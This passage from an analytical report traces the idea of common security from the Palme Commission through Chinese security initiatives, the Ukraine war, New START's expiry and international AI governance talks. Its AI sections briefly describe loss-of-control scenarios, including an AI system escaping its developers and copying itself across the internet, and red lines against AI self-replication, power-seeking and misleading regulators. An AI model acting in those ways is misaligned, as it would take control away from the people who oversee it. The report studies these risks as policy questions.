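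In the same speech, Xi said that strengthening an alliance aimed at a third party did not help common security, and that Asians should uphold the security of Asia. He added that Asia remained open to the world. Critics nevertheless saw the speech as an attack on American alliances with countries such as Japan and South Korea. Takagi (2014), in *Xi Jinping's New Asian Security Concept*, called it an attempt to build a regional order that suited China. The Asan Forum's *What to Make of Xi Jinping's Vision for Asian Security?* treated it as strategic rhetoric rather than a significant new concept.

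Xi proposed the Global Security Initiative in April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In *Global Security Initiative*, Chen (2025), who heads a research institute under China's foreign ministry, presents it as a way for countries to achieve common security. *The Global Security Initiative Concept Paper* (2023), published by the ministry, sets out six commitments, including respect for every country's territory and attention to its "legitimate security concerns". It also lists 20 areas for cooperation, including AI. China issued a separate AI governance initiative later that year.

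The paper also endorses indivisible security, a phrase that Zha (2023), in *The Chinese Offer of a Global Security Initiative*, had found more often in Russian statements. In Ukraine, respecting territory conflicted with addressing Russia's concerns, and the ministry did not say which should come first. It called only for a political settlement of the "Ukraine crisis" through dialogue.

Palme's commission left NATO and the Warsaw Pact in place and asked both to reduce their forces under verification. Chinese officials instead describe alliances as a cause of insecurity, and neither Xi's speech nor the 2023 paper offers ceilings, deadlines or inspections for China's own forces. Their complaint still has some merit, because by Jervis's reasoning a defensive alliance can look threatening to the country it faces. Chinese leaders may therefore sincerely fear American bases near their coast.

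But China's neighbours had fears of their own. Three weeks before the Shanghai speech, a Chinese state company had moved an oil rig into waters that Vietnam also claimed, and ships from the two countries collided near it. Vietnam had no alliance with the United States, so an end to American alliances would not have made it feel safer.

### A veto over neighbours

Russia and China both appealed to the rule that no state should gain security at another's expense, which supporters of the Palme Commission would find hard to reject. The rule does not specify who decides when a state has broken it. If the state taking a defensive step decides, the rule restrains no one, but if the other state decides, it can block any such step by saying it feels threatened.

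The commission largely avoided this problem because it was writing about two alliances of comparable strength. Either could refuse a bad bargain, and any agreement would mainly have limited their own forces. Russia sent its drafts to Washington and NATO, but the main concession it wanted was Ukraine's freedom to choose its allies, and Ukraine was not a party to either draft. A model with only two states cannot represent this case, because it has no third state that could be harmed by an agreement between the other two.

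Ukraine also had a right to security under the commission's first principle, and good reason to want protection. It had given up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its soil after Russia, the United States and Britain promised in 1994 to respect its borders, but Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Treaty between The United States of America and the Russian Federation* (2021), the second of the December drafts, shows how the rule could work as a veto. Each country would have had to keep its forces out of any area where the other might perceive them as a threat, except on its own national territory. Russian fears alone could therefore have been enough to bar American troops from Poland. Russian troops were then massing on their own side of the Ukrainian border, and the draft would have allowed this however much it frightened Ukrainians.

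## The 2022 Common Security report and the war in Ukraine

Three organisations published a successor to the Palme report in April 2022, two months after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They were the Olof Palme International Center, which belongs to the Swedish labour movement; the International Peace Bureau (IPB), a federation of peace groups; and the International Trade Union Confederation. They had begun planning in 2020 and held seven online panel discussions between June 2021 and February 2022, so they did most of the work before the invasion.

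### The new commission and its programme

An advisory commission of 18 people helped the sponsors. It included Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand; Jan Eliasson, a former deputy secretary-general of the United Nations; and several trade unionists and campaigners. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist, came from China, which had no member on the 1982 commission. The new commission had a Russian member, Alexey Gromyko, who directed the Institute of Europe at the Russian Academy of Sciences, but no member from Ukraine.

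Palme's commissioners had adopted their report and put their disagreements in writing. The members of the 2022 group only gave advice and, according to a footnote, did not necessarily share all the views in the report. Gromyko may therefore have been listed without accepting the passages that condemned the invasion. The group also had less political standing, with one former head of government compared with five on Palme's commission.

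The sponsors replaced the principles of 1982 with six new ones:

1. All people have a right to human security, meaning freedom from fear and from want.
2. Peaceful and sustainable life depends on trust between nations and peoples.
3. Common security requires nuclear disarmament, strong limits on conventional weapons and lower military spending.
4. Many of the world's problems call for cooperation between states and the rule of law.
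5. Dialogue, conflict prevention and confidence-building measures must replace aggression and military force as ways to settle disputes.
6. Regulation and international law must cover new military technologies, including AI and those used in cyberspace and outer space.

The recommendations fell into four groups:

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Global architecture for peace | A second Helsinki process in 2025, a UN peace conference every three years, immediate American-Russian talks on strategic stability |
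| Disarmament and development | A worldwide commitment to cut military spending by 2 per cent a year, with the savings going to development, peacebuilding and climate-friendly jobs |
| Nuclear arms control | A return to lost agreements such as the INF Treaty, a promise by every nuclear state not to use the weapons first |
| New military technologies and space | Bans on autonomous weapons, on automated control of nuclear weapons and on cyber attacks against nuclear command systems |

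The proposed spending cut was modest. World military spending was almost $2 trillion in 2020, so a 2 per cent cut would have freed about $40 billion in the first year. At 2 per cent a year, spending would have taken about 34 years to fall by half. The sponsors did not explain how countries should share the cut, or whether a country under attack should take part. They wanted a special session of the UN General Assembly to agree on it in 2023 or 2024, but the session never took place. Müller, Brandt and Braun noted in *Gemeinsame Sicherheit* (2023) that annual spending had by then passed $2.2 trillion.

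### What changed from 1982

The Palme Commission's first principle was that every nation has a right to security, and *Common Security 2022* extended this right to every person. The report listed climate change and pandemics alongside nuclear war as threats to human existence, and discussed inequality, authoritarian government and the exclusion of women from peace talks. It continued to broaden the concept of common security, as the Palme Commission had begun to do in 1989.

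The change was hard to reconcile with the original idea. Notes for the project in the International Peace Bureau's *Common Security Report 2022* describe common security as "security with" an adversary instead of "security against" one. Human security means protecting individuals, often from their own government. Reiner Braun, the IPB's director, concluded in the notes that the two strategies involve different actors and levels of politics and "cannot be unified", though a peace policy could borrow from both. He also warned that governments could misuse human security to justify wars of intervention.

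The sponsors dropped the old principles on military superiority and linkage, which dealt directly with hostile states. They took a harder line on alliances than Palme's commission, asking governments to discourage new ones and reassess existing ones. Braun went further in his notes, proposing to dissolve military pacts, "especially the NATO".

AI appears in the 2022 programme only as a military technology. The Olof Palme International Center and its partners argued that nobody could rely on algorithms to pick lawful targets, and that automated systems would leave less time to recognise a false alarm. They did not consider that an AI system might escape its makers' control and endanger both its owner and the owner's rival. The comparison between AI and nuclear war became common only after OpenAI released ChatGPT seven months later.

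### An invasion before publication

The sponsors called the invasion "a catastrophic breakdown in common security" and a flagrant violation of the UN Charter. They called for an immediate ceasefire and peace settlement, in the interests of both the Ukrainian and Russian peoples. In her foreword, Anna Sundström, who headed the Palme Center, acknowledged that some readers would think it naive to discuss disarmament at such a time. She answered that the world needed a stronger case for peace more than ever.

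The recommendations did not set out terms for ending the war or address whether other countries should send Ukraine weapons. The sponsors wrote that deterrence had "categorically failed" to achieve peace. The invasion is weak evidence for that claim because Ukraine belonged to no alliance that had promised to defend it, and in December 2021 President Joe Biden had ruled out sending American troops there. Georgia, which Russia invaded in 2008, was also outside NATO.

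### The case that the war refuted the idea

Common security is meant for rivals who arm because they are afraid. Reinhard Wolf, a German scholar of international relations, argued in July 2023 that anyone who still wanted to build on the concept had not understood the fundamental causes of the war. According to his opponents Müller and colleagues, he thought a ceasefire or a half-baked compromise would only interrupt the fighting, and that Ukraine deserved support as long as its people wished to resist.

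Much of the evidence about Vladimir Putin's motives supports Wolf. In July 2021 Putin published an essay claiming that Russians and Ukrainians were one people. In September 2022 he declared four Ukrainian regions part of Russia. A government that wanted only a neutral neighbour had no need to do this. When Finland and Sweden decided to join NATO in May 2022, he said that their membership posed no direct threat, even though Finland's entry would roughly double the alliance's land border with Russia. He did promise a response to any new military infrastructure in the two countries.

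Fear may still have contributed to Putin's decision to invade. He had complained about NATO enlargement for years, and Western help for the Ukrainian army may have alarmed him. But a ruler can be both afraid and ambitious, and reassurance only addresses the fear.

Some critics went further and argued that Western restraint had encouraged the attack. A writer in APuZ (2023), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, held that nothing provokes Putin more than a resolve not to provoke him. The writer cited the refusal to give Ukraine a plan for joining NATO and Berlin's approval of Nord Stream 2, a gas pipeline that bypassed Ukraine. In terms of the assurance game, Germany was restraining itself towards a player who preferred to arm while the other side did not.

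That is a plausible reading of the years after 2014, when Russia faced limited consequences for taking Crimea. But Western policy was mixed. NATO had promised Ukraine membership in 2008 without setting a date or offering protection in the meantime, and its members later trained Ukrainian troops. Russia could see the promise as a threat even though Ukraine could not rely on it for defence. The outcome therefore cannot show how either consistent reassurance or a firm guarantee would have worked.

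Critics also doubted that Russia would keep any promise it made. Moscow had broken its 1994 commitment to respect Ukraine's borders, and Russian officials had denied in early 2022 that they planned to invade. Müller and colleagues replied that Putin had kept some understandings even during the war, and cited an agreement to let Ukrainian grain cross the Black Sea. Russia had left that agreement in July 2023, three months before their article appeared.

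The grain agreement worked for a year because Russia benefited from it every month and everyone could see whether the ships were sailing. By contrast, a country may learn that a promise not to invade it was false only when the invasion begins. The Palme Commission relied instead on verified limits on forces, which can provide warning and make an invasion harder to prepare. Russia's record is a reason to demand strict verification, and perhaps a third-party guarantee, but it does not show that verified limits are useless.

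### The replies

Defenders of common security answered that Russia had violated the concept. The Olof Palme International Center and its partners wrote that states must respect the ban on the use of force and "the inviolability of borders". This is a good answer to anyone who uses the concept to excuse the invasion, but it doesn't solve Ukraine's problem, because common security contains no procedure for stopping a state that breaks its rules. Collective security is supposed to provide one, but Russia could veto any action by the UN Security Council. The sponsors therefore wanted to give the General Assembly more power, but that would require changing the UN Charter, which Russia could also block.

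A second reply was that governments had abandoned common security long before the invasion. The International Peace Bureau said that opponents of common security had become dominant by 2001. Müller and colleagues regretted that the European states that had gained most from the INF Treaty did too little to save it. They agreed with Wolf that powerful states must earn trust, but applied this to the United States as well, because of its 2003 invasion of Iraq.

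The agreements had decayed, but the ABM and INF treaties concerned missiles and probably would not have protected Ukraine. The treaty on conventional forces in Europe might have helped more, but Russia had suspended it. A successor to the 1986 Stockholm document was still in force in February 2022, and Ukraine used it to ask Russia to explain the troops near the Ukrainian border. Russia did not answer. Western intelligence agencies could see the build-up anyway and warned publicly of an attack. The warning helped Ukraine and its supporters prepare, but it did not stop the Russian government, which had already decided to attack.

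The danger of nuclear war is the best reply to doubts about common security. Müller and colleagues asserted in their article's subtitle that common security mattered even more than in the Cold War. They counted 12,512 nuclear weapons worldwide, of which Russia and the United States held 11,133, or about 89 per cent. They feared that a war neither side could win on the battlefield would draw NATO in and end in a nuclear exchange. Enemies need arrangements to prevent such an exchange more than friends do. Egon Bahr met much the same disbelief in 1963, two years after the Berlin Wall went up, when he proposed changing the Soviet bloc by engaging with it.

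This reply supports a narrower policy than intended. It gives Washington and Moscow reason to keep lines of communication open, limit their arsenals and avoid fighting each other. They did some of this. Their armed forces opened a hotline within days of the invasion, and NATO declined to enforce a no-fly zone over Ukraine. But the nuclear danger is not evidence that Russia would accept a new European security order on terms that left Ukraine safe. An agreement that reduced the nuclear risk by giving Russia more Ukrainian territory would have shifted the danger to a third country, as the Russian drafts of December 2021 would have.

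### Sweden joins NATO

Within weeks, Palme's own party, the Social Democrats, abandoned military non-alignment. Sweden had stayed out of military alliances for about two centuries, and the party had reaffirmed that policy at a congress in November 2021. On 8 March 2022, two weeks into the war, Prime Minister Magdalena Andersson still made a security dilemma argument against applying to NATO, saying it would further destabilise northern Europe. Her party's leadership reversed its position on 15 May, and Sweden applied three days later. Turkey and Hungary delayed its entry until March 2024.

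Some of the people involved in the application had recently supported the common security project. Ann Linde, the foreign minister who signed it, had spoken at one of the project's panel discussions six months earlier. Hans Dahlgren, a former adviser to Palme and the minister for EU affairs in the government that applied, had spoken at the project's launch.

The Social Democrats tried to keep part of the old policy by opposing permanent foreign bases and nuclear weapons on Swedish soil. These limits would have made NATO membership less alarming to Russia. But in December 2023, a new conservative-led government signed an agreement giving American forces access to 17 Swedish military sites, with no explicit ban on nuclear weapons. Sweden had concluded that, as a small country near an aggressive one, it needed allies more than it needed to avoid alarming Russia. Putin's mild reaction in 2022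 made that judgement easier to defend.

### The German Social Democrats change course

Germany's Social Democratic Party had a longer attachment to the idea. Its 2021 election programme still said that peace in Europe was possible only with Russia, never against it. Three days after the invasion began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz, a Social Democrat, announced a *Zeitenwende*, or turning point, and a special fund of €100 billion for the armed forces. In December 2023 a party congress resolved that Europe would have to organise its security against Russia unless something fundamental changed there.

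In June 2025 more than 100 party members challenged this course in a manifesto, the SPD-Friedenskreise's *Friedenssicherung in Europa durch Verteidigungsfähigkeit, Rüstungskontrolle und Verständigung* (2025). The signatories included Rolf Mützenich, who had led the party in parliament until that February; the foreign policy specialist Ralf Stegner; and a former colleague of Bahr's. The historian Peter Brandt, Willy Brandt's son, signed too. He had sat on the 2022 advisory commission and helped write the reply to Wolf.

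The signatories called common security the only responsible way to prevent war across ideological divisions. They described Russia's attack as illegal but blamed the West for weakening the European order, citing NATO's bombing of Serbia in 1999, the Iraq war and the loss of arms control treaties. They wanted European forces that could defend the continent without the United States and were equipped in a way that would not create new risks. They did not ask Germany to disarm, but they opposed stationing new American intermediate-range missiles there and fixing the military budget at 3.5 or 5 per cent of national output.

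The signatories proposed a cautious return to common security, beginning with limits on escalation, minimum humanitarian standards and technical cooperation on disaster relief or cyber security. Talks with Moscow about a European order would come only after the fighting had stopped. Responsible Statecraft's *Does Germany's ruling coalition have a peace problem?* notes that most of the signatories had supported Scholz's change of course in 2022, so they were not simply repeating long-held views.

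Boris Pistorius, the Social Democratic defence minister, rejected the manifesto as a "denial of reality", according to Adnkronos' *Germany, Internal SPD manifesto calls for resumption of direct diplomatic relations* (2025). He also accused the signatories of abusing the public's wish for peace (Moegling, 2025, *„Die ewig Gestrigen der Sicherheits- und Außenpolitik“?*). Another SPD member of parliament, Pantazis (2025), called it irresponsible appeasement in *Dieses sogenannte Manifest ist kein SPD-Kurs* and added that Ukrainians knew from experience that peace without freedom meant subjugation. The party's co-leader, Lars Klingbeil, was milder, telling an interviewer that military strength and diplomacy were "two sides of the same coin" (Sexton, 2025, *Germany updates*).

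Klingbeil gave his main answer in a speech to the party congress that month, saying that "Putin is not Gorbachev", as quoted by OSW, a Polish research centre. Moegling, who sympathises with the manifesto, objects that nobody had claimed he was. But the signatories had cited the INF Treaty as a success for common security, and that success depended heavily on Gorbachev. They could have replied that Willy Brandt had signed treaties with Brezhnev, who was no reformer. Brezhnev, however, wanted the West to accept Europe's existing borders, which Brandt could do without taking land from anyone, whereas Putin was fighting to change those borders.

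Moegling noted that the demand for defensive forces is hard to put into practice, because air defence systems such as Patriot mainly protect, but artillery, tanks and combat drones serve attack and defence equally well. Kokoshin and other Soviet researchers had faced the same problem in the 1980s. The manifesto's opponents insisted that Germany also needed long-range missiles to deter an attack. Moegling thought a Russian attack on NATO unlikely, given how many troops and weapons NATO's European members had and how slowly Russia had progressed in Ukraine.

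The congress did not vote on the manifesto. A motion against a fixed spending target of 5 per cent failed, but 35 per cent of delegates supported it. Klingbeil kept his post with only about 65 per cent of the vote, which may partly reflect discontent over defence, though he had also just led the party through a disastrous election. Younger delegates were among the manifesto's strongest critics. Germany's main peace research institutes took a middle position that summer. In the Friedensgutachten's *Europäische Sicherheit braucht mehr als Waffen* (2025), they accepted that Europe must do more for its own defence and wanted governments to combine this with long-term plans for peace.

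### After New START

The manifesto also called for renewing New START, which allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2023 Putin suspended Russia's participation, citing Western support for Ukraine. Palme's commission had opposed linking arms control to other disputes in this way. Russia still promised to respect the limits. Without inspections, American officials could only estimate whether it did, and they thought it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for parts of 2024.

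In September 2025 the Kremlin offered to keep to New START's main limits for a year after the treaty expired, without verification. Donald Trump said this sounded like a good idea but apparently never replied, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, leaving the two largest nuclear arsenals without an agreed cap for the first time in more than half a century. Trump called that day for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty", according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026). He wanted China to join it, but Beijing refused, The Washington Times (2026) reported.

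Hours later the Pentagon announced that the two countries would resume high-level military talks, which had stopped in 2021 (The Moscow Times, 2026). On 11 February Russia said it would observe the old limits as long as the United States did (Rachel Wolf, 2026, *Russia agrees to abide by expired New START nuclear arms limits*). That is how a player in an assurance game behaves, but each government now had to judge the other's restraint without inspectors. Although satellites can count silos and submarines, they cannot show how many warheads are on each missile.

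No negotiations followed. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in offering new initiatives (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that talks should have begun "yesterday" because they would take so long (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

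By then few European governments would defend common security as a policy towards Russia. Its open supporters were mainly peace organisations, some trade unionists and a minority of Social Democrats. China still used the term for its own purposes. The commission's first premise, that nobody can win a nuclear war, had much wider support. Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping reaffirmed it in a declaration in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Xinhua's *Full text* (2026). They set no timetable and did not mention Ukraine. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals.

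Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, dismissed the nuclear pledge as a recycled vow from 1985 and pointed out that Reagan and Gorbachev had at least named Afghanistan in their 1987 summit statement. The leaders of Russia, the United States, China, Britain and France had also jointly made the same pledge on 3 January 2022, seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine.

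## AI as a danger shared by rival states, 2023 and 2024

The sponsors of the 2022 report had treated AI only as a military technology. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of three leading AI companies signed it: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. So did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in the field. Scientists at Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences also signed, as did one from the Russian Association of Artificial Intelligence.

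The sentence did not say who should cooperate with whom. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, was more specific in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). He argued that the world had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war and that AI needed the same level of effort. He did not mention Palme or common security. The precedent was also weaker than he suggested, since several of the main arms control treaties had collapsed by then.

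### The scientists' dialogues

In October 2023 Bengio, Stuart Russell of UC Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua started the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). At the first meeting, in Oxford, participants asked governments, especially those of leading AI nations, to "rein in reckless competition", according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

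At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the participants agreed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They recalled that scientists and governments had helped to avert thermonuclear catastrophe "in the depths of the Cold War", and they proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, unduly increase its own power, give substantial help in designing weapons of mass destruction, or carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own. Nor should any system be able to mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do these things. The participants also proposed that governments register the largest models and training runs, and that developers be able to sell to the world market only if their country's rules satisfied an international audit.

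Senior Chinese officials met the scientists on the second day and were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, but this did not commit them to anything. IAPS's *International AI safety dialogues* likens such meetings to "track II" diplomacy, in which people who do not represent their governments talk in place of official representatives. Most participants in AI safety dialogues have a technical background, like the Pugwash scientists and unlike Palme's commissioners.

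### Bletchley and China's initiative

Governments took up the subject at the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States, China and Ukraine but not Russia, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. They agreed that frontier AI might cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or because people failed to control it. They also agreed that many of the risks were international by nature and that countries could best deal with them together.

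The declaration does not mention military AI or an attack by one signatory on another, which probably made it easier for both Washington and Beijing to sign. Governments promised to study the risks together and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country, but they accepted no limits or inspections.

China had published its own proposal two weeks earlier and circulated it at the United Nations. In its *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs asked all countries to commit to "common, comprehensive, cooperative, and sustainable security", a phrase from Xi Jinping's 2014 speech in Shanghai. The ministry did not define "common security" for AI or explain how one country's safety might depend on its rival's. It wanted AI to remain under human control, major countries to be prudent about military uses, and governments to keep it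 from terrorists and criminals. It also supported United Nations discussions about an international institution to govern AI.

The ministry also opposed "exclusive groups" and barriers in the AI supply chain. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, so the initiative was partly a complaint about American policy. Its call for AI technologies to be available on open-source terms also created an internal tension, because misuse is harder to prevent and trace once anyone can download a model, as IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* notes.

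### Few uses of the name

China's initiative contains the clearest explicit use of "common security" for AI in these two years. Neither the governments at Bletchley nor the scientists in Beijing used the phrase, and writers who mention Palme in connection with frontier AI are hard to find.

Many works on governing AI draw lessons from nuclear history, and Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 of them. One, by Boudreaux and colleagues, comes close to Palme's reasoning. They argue that the superpowers could agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, only after each had become vulnerable to the other and both saw a benefit in restraint. They think a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an idea of what "AI stability" would mean. A Canadian proposal, the *Framework Convention on Global AI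 Challenges*, comes close to the commission's second premise when it warns that governments may be unable to keep their own citizens safe without cooperating. Both comparisons with Palme are this report's own.

The scientists preferred to call AI safety a "global public good", a phrase they used in Oxford and in the title of their September 2024 statement from Venice, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. A public good, such as clean air, benefits everyone, including people who did not pay for it, and one person can use it without leaving less for others. The typical obstacle to providing one is free-riding, since each country would like the others to bear the cost. Common security deals with a different obstacle, the fear that a rival will take advantage of restraint, which could lead a country to race even if it paid its full share of safety research.

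### Three dangers

Appeals for cooperation on AI often combine three dangers: an attack by a rival state using AI, misuse by third parties such as terrorists, and loss of control. According to ASIS International, the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* divides risks into misuse, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. Misuse could include both an attack by a government and a fraud by a criminal, but these call for different kinds of agreement, because a rival government has to be a party to any deal, while a criminal gang is only the target of one.

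| Danger | Source of the harm | Why a rival's cooperation helps | Closest nuclear case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack by a rival | A hostile government | Each side's precautions may frighten the other | The opposing arsenals of 1982 |
| Misuse by third parties | Terrorists, criminals or smaller states | A dangerous model from either country can reach them | The spread of nuclear weapons |
| Loss of control | An AI system that nobody can stop | An accident in either country can harm both | A reactor accident with fallout across borders |

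Only an attack by a rival closely resembles the danger of 1982, when each side's weapons threatened the other. The commission's third premise, that a rival's fear is a danger to oneself, applies directly to two armed forces that use AI to find targets or break into networks. The second premise is weaker here, because a country can protect its computers to some extent, while nobody in 1982 could stop a missile attack.

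The second premise matters most for misuse by third parties. However well the United States guards its own models, a terrorist may use a Chinese one, and China has the same problem with American models. Neither government has to trust the other's intentions very far, since neither wants a terrorist group to have a biological weapon. IDAIS scientists concentrated on this danger at their fifth meeting, in London in April 2026. They warned that within a year people with little technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states could manage before. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes this as a "common threat" that the signatories wanted states to recognise.

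Loss of control requires no hostile intent. The Palme Commission also worried about accidents, but mainly because an error might start a war between forces already aimed at each other. In September 1980, the month of the commission's first meeting, an American Titan II missile exploded in its silo in Arkansas, killing an American airman but harming nobody in the Soviet Union. An AI system that escaped its developers and copied itself across the internet would not be confined to the country where it was built.

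Suppose that countries A and B each run one advanced AI project, and that each project has a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) of an accident that would devastate both countries. The chance of at least one accident is then 9.75 per cent. If A stops its own project, the risk to A falls to 5 per cent, even if B does nothing in return. If A continues but helps B to halve the risk of B's project, the total falls to about 7.4 per cent, even if B remains hostile. In 1982, by contrast, scrapping American missiles would not have removed any of the Soviet missiles aimed at American cities.

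A shared danger may make cooperation easier, depending on how each government judges the risks of its own project and its rival's. Suppose government A thinks its own project has a 1 per cent chance of causing disaster and government B's has a 20 per cent chance. If A also thinks that finishing first would let it stop B's project, racing looks safer to A. B may think the same about A. The two governments can therefore agree that loss of control would be a catastrophe for both, and still each conclude that the other should slow down.

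In *Implications of Artificial General Intelligence on National and International Security*, Bengio distinguishes between threats from adversaries, "rogue" AI that humans cannot control, and threats to democracy and the rule of law. He warns that a remedy for one may worsen another. In what he calls "a race where everyone could lose", a government that rushes to build human-level AI before its adversaries may reduce the threat from them, but it has less time for safety work, so an accident becomes more likely.

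Even direct help with a rival's safety carries risks. Bengio points out that some safety research would reduce the risks if everyone had it, but some would increase them by making everyone's AI more capable. Ding's study of nuclear safety, as summarised by Hatz, found a related difficulty when the United States tried to share safety methods with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a good deal of trust, because either side might reveal something sensitive.

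### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met once in Geneva, on 14 May 2024. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson* (2024) lists American officials from the White House and the departments of State and Commerce. The Chinese delegation came from several ministries, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither list includes a defence ministry, so the talks were better suited to discussing misuse and accidents than the danger of an attack.

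The two governments published separate accounts, in which both called the discussion constructive but each criticized the other. The Americans said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". CGTN's *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI* (2024) reported that the Chinese delegation protested against American "restrictions and repression" in AI and wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. China-US Focus reported that the Chinese delegates had tried to reverse the American limits on technology exports. Washington had come to discuss safety, while Beijing wanted to discuss chips as well, and each could reasonably see the other's subject as a threat to its own security.

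Biden and Xi did agree on a narrower point when they met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirming that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this together before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024).

The Lima statement concerns AI, but the danger it addresses is the older one of nuclear war. A computer that mistook a false alarm for an attack and launched missiles in reply could destroy both countries, so each is safer if the other keeps people in charge. Neither leader gave up a weapon, defined human control or offered a way to verify it. A satellite can photograph a silo but cannot show whether a person or a computer would give the order to fire. The statement most resembled the declaration that Reagan and Gorbachev made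 in Geneva in 1985.

The official accounts agree on human control of nuclear weapons but differ on other AI risks. In the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), both leaders affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and stressed prudence in military AI. The Chinese account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes neither point and refers instead to international cooperation and "AI for good for all". The omission is odd because China had called for prudence in military AI in its own initiative a year earlier. Perhaps Beijing did not want to appear to have accepted an American agenda.

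### The dispute over national security

Some writers thought the language of national security was itself an obstacle. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, argued that in about two years AI companies had gone from promising benefits for all of humanity to warning that China might build the most powerful AI first. Altman, for example, wrote that a Chinese government that led in AI would force companies elsewhere to hand over their users' data. Scholars call this securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem legitimate.

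Werner's main point was that Chinese leaders can also hear these warnings. If they believe that second place means permanent subjection, they have strong reasons to catch up whatever the consequences. If they cannot catch up, they may try to halt American progress by disrupting the supply of advanced chips or even attacking Taiwan. American officials would then take China's efforts as proof that the warnings were right. This is the security dilemma, which Werner calls a feedback loop.

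The evidence for the last step is mixed. Werner cites a $47.5 billion Chinese investment fund for the chip industry, announced in May 2024, and Chinese limits on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. Both followed American export controls, so they are better evidence of how Beijing reacted to American policy than of how it reacted to company rhetoric. The fund was the third of its kind in ten years, which suggests that China would have invested heavily anyway.

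Werner conceded that competition with China was almost the only argument that could win bipartisan support in the United States for large public investments. Werner also believed that AI was too powerful to let rivals have the advantage, and did not want China to reach parity, but thought that cooperation would meet legitimate security concerns better than a race.

One reply is that national security does not have to mean racing. Bengio treats loss of control as a national security threat in its own right. He wants governments to oversee private laboratories much more closely, partly to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands, and he wants treaties that governments can verify. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* goes further and argues against the race on grounds of national interest. Cold War history supports this reply.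 McNamara argued against a missile defence race while he was secretary of defence, and Palme's commissioners never denied that nuclear weapons were a security matter. They disagreed with their governments about what would make a country secure.

The reply works only if officials take the shared dangers as seriously as they take the rival. Security agencies know how to protect secrets and study an adversary, but secrecy can damage the trust that cooperation needs. Zaidi and Dafoe drew that conclusion from the early nuclear years, in work that Hatz reviews. Three days after the Lima meeting, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed, as its top recommendation for the year, a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for human-level AI.

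Xi had also objected in Lima, telling Biden that countries should not "overstretch the national security concept" or use it as a pretext for containing others. The criticism served China's interest in obtaining American chips, and Xi had himself broadened the concept with his idea of "comprehensive" security, which included natural disasters.

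## Can anyone win an AI race? Arguments of 2024 and 2025

The Palme Commission based its case on the premise that nobody can win a nuclear war. The case for common security in AI is weaker if one country could build superintelligence first, keep it under control and use it to dominate the others. A government that expected to win this way would have little reason to care whether its rival felt safe.

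In 2024 several influential Americans thought their country could win an AI race and had to. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that superintelligence would bring a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority" and looked forward to an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. They had in mind a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who made the term well known in a 2014 book, defined it as an advantage sufficient to achieve "complete world domination".

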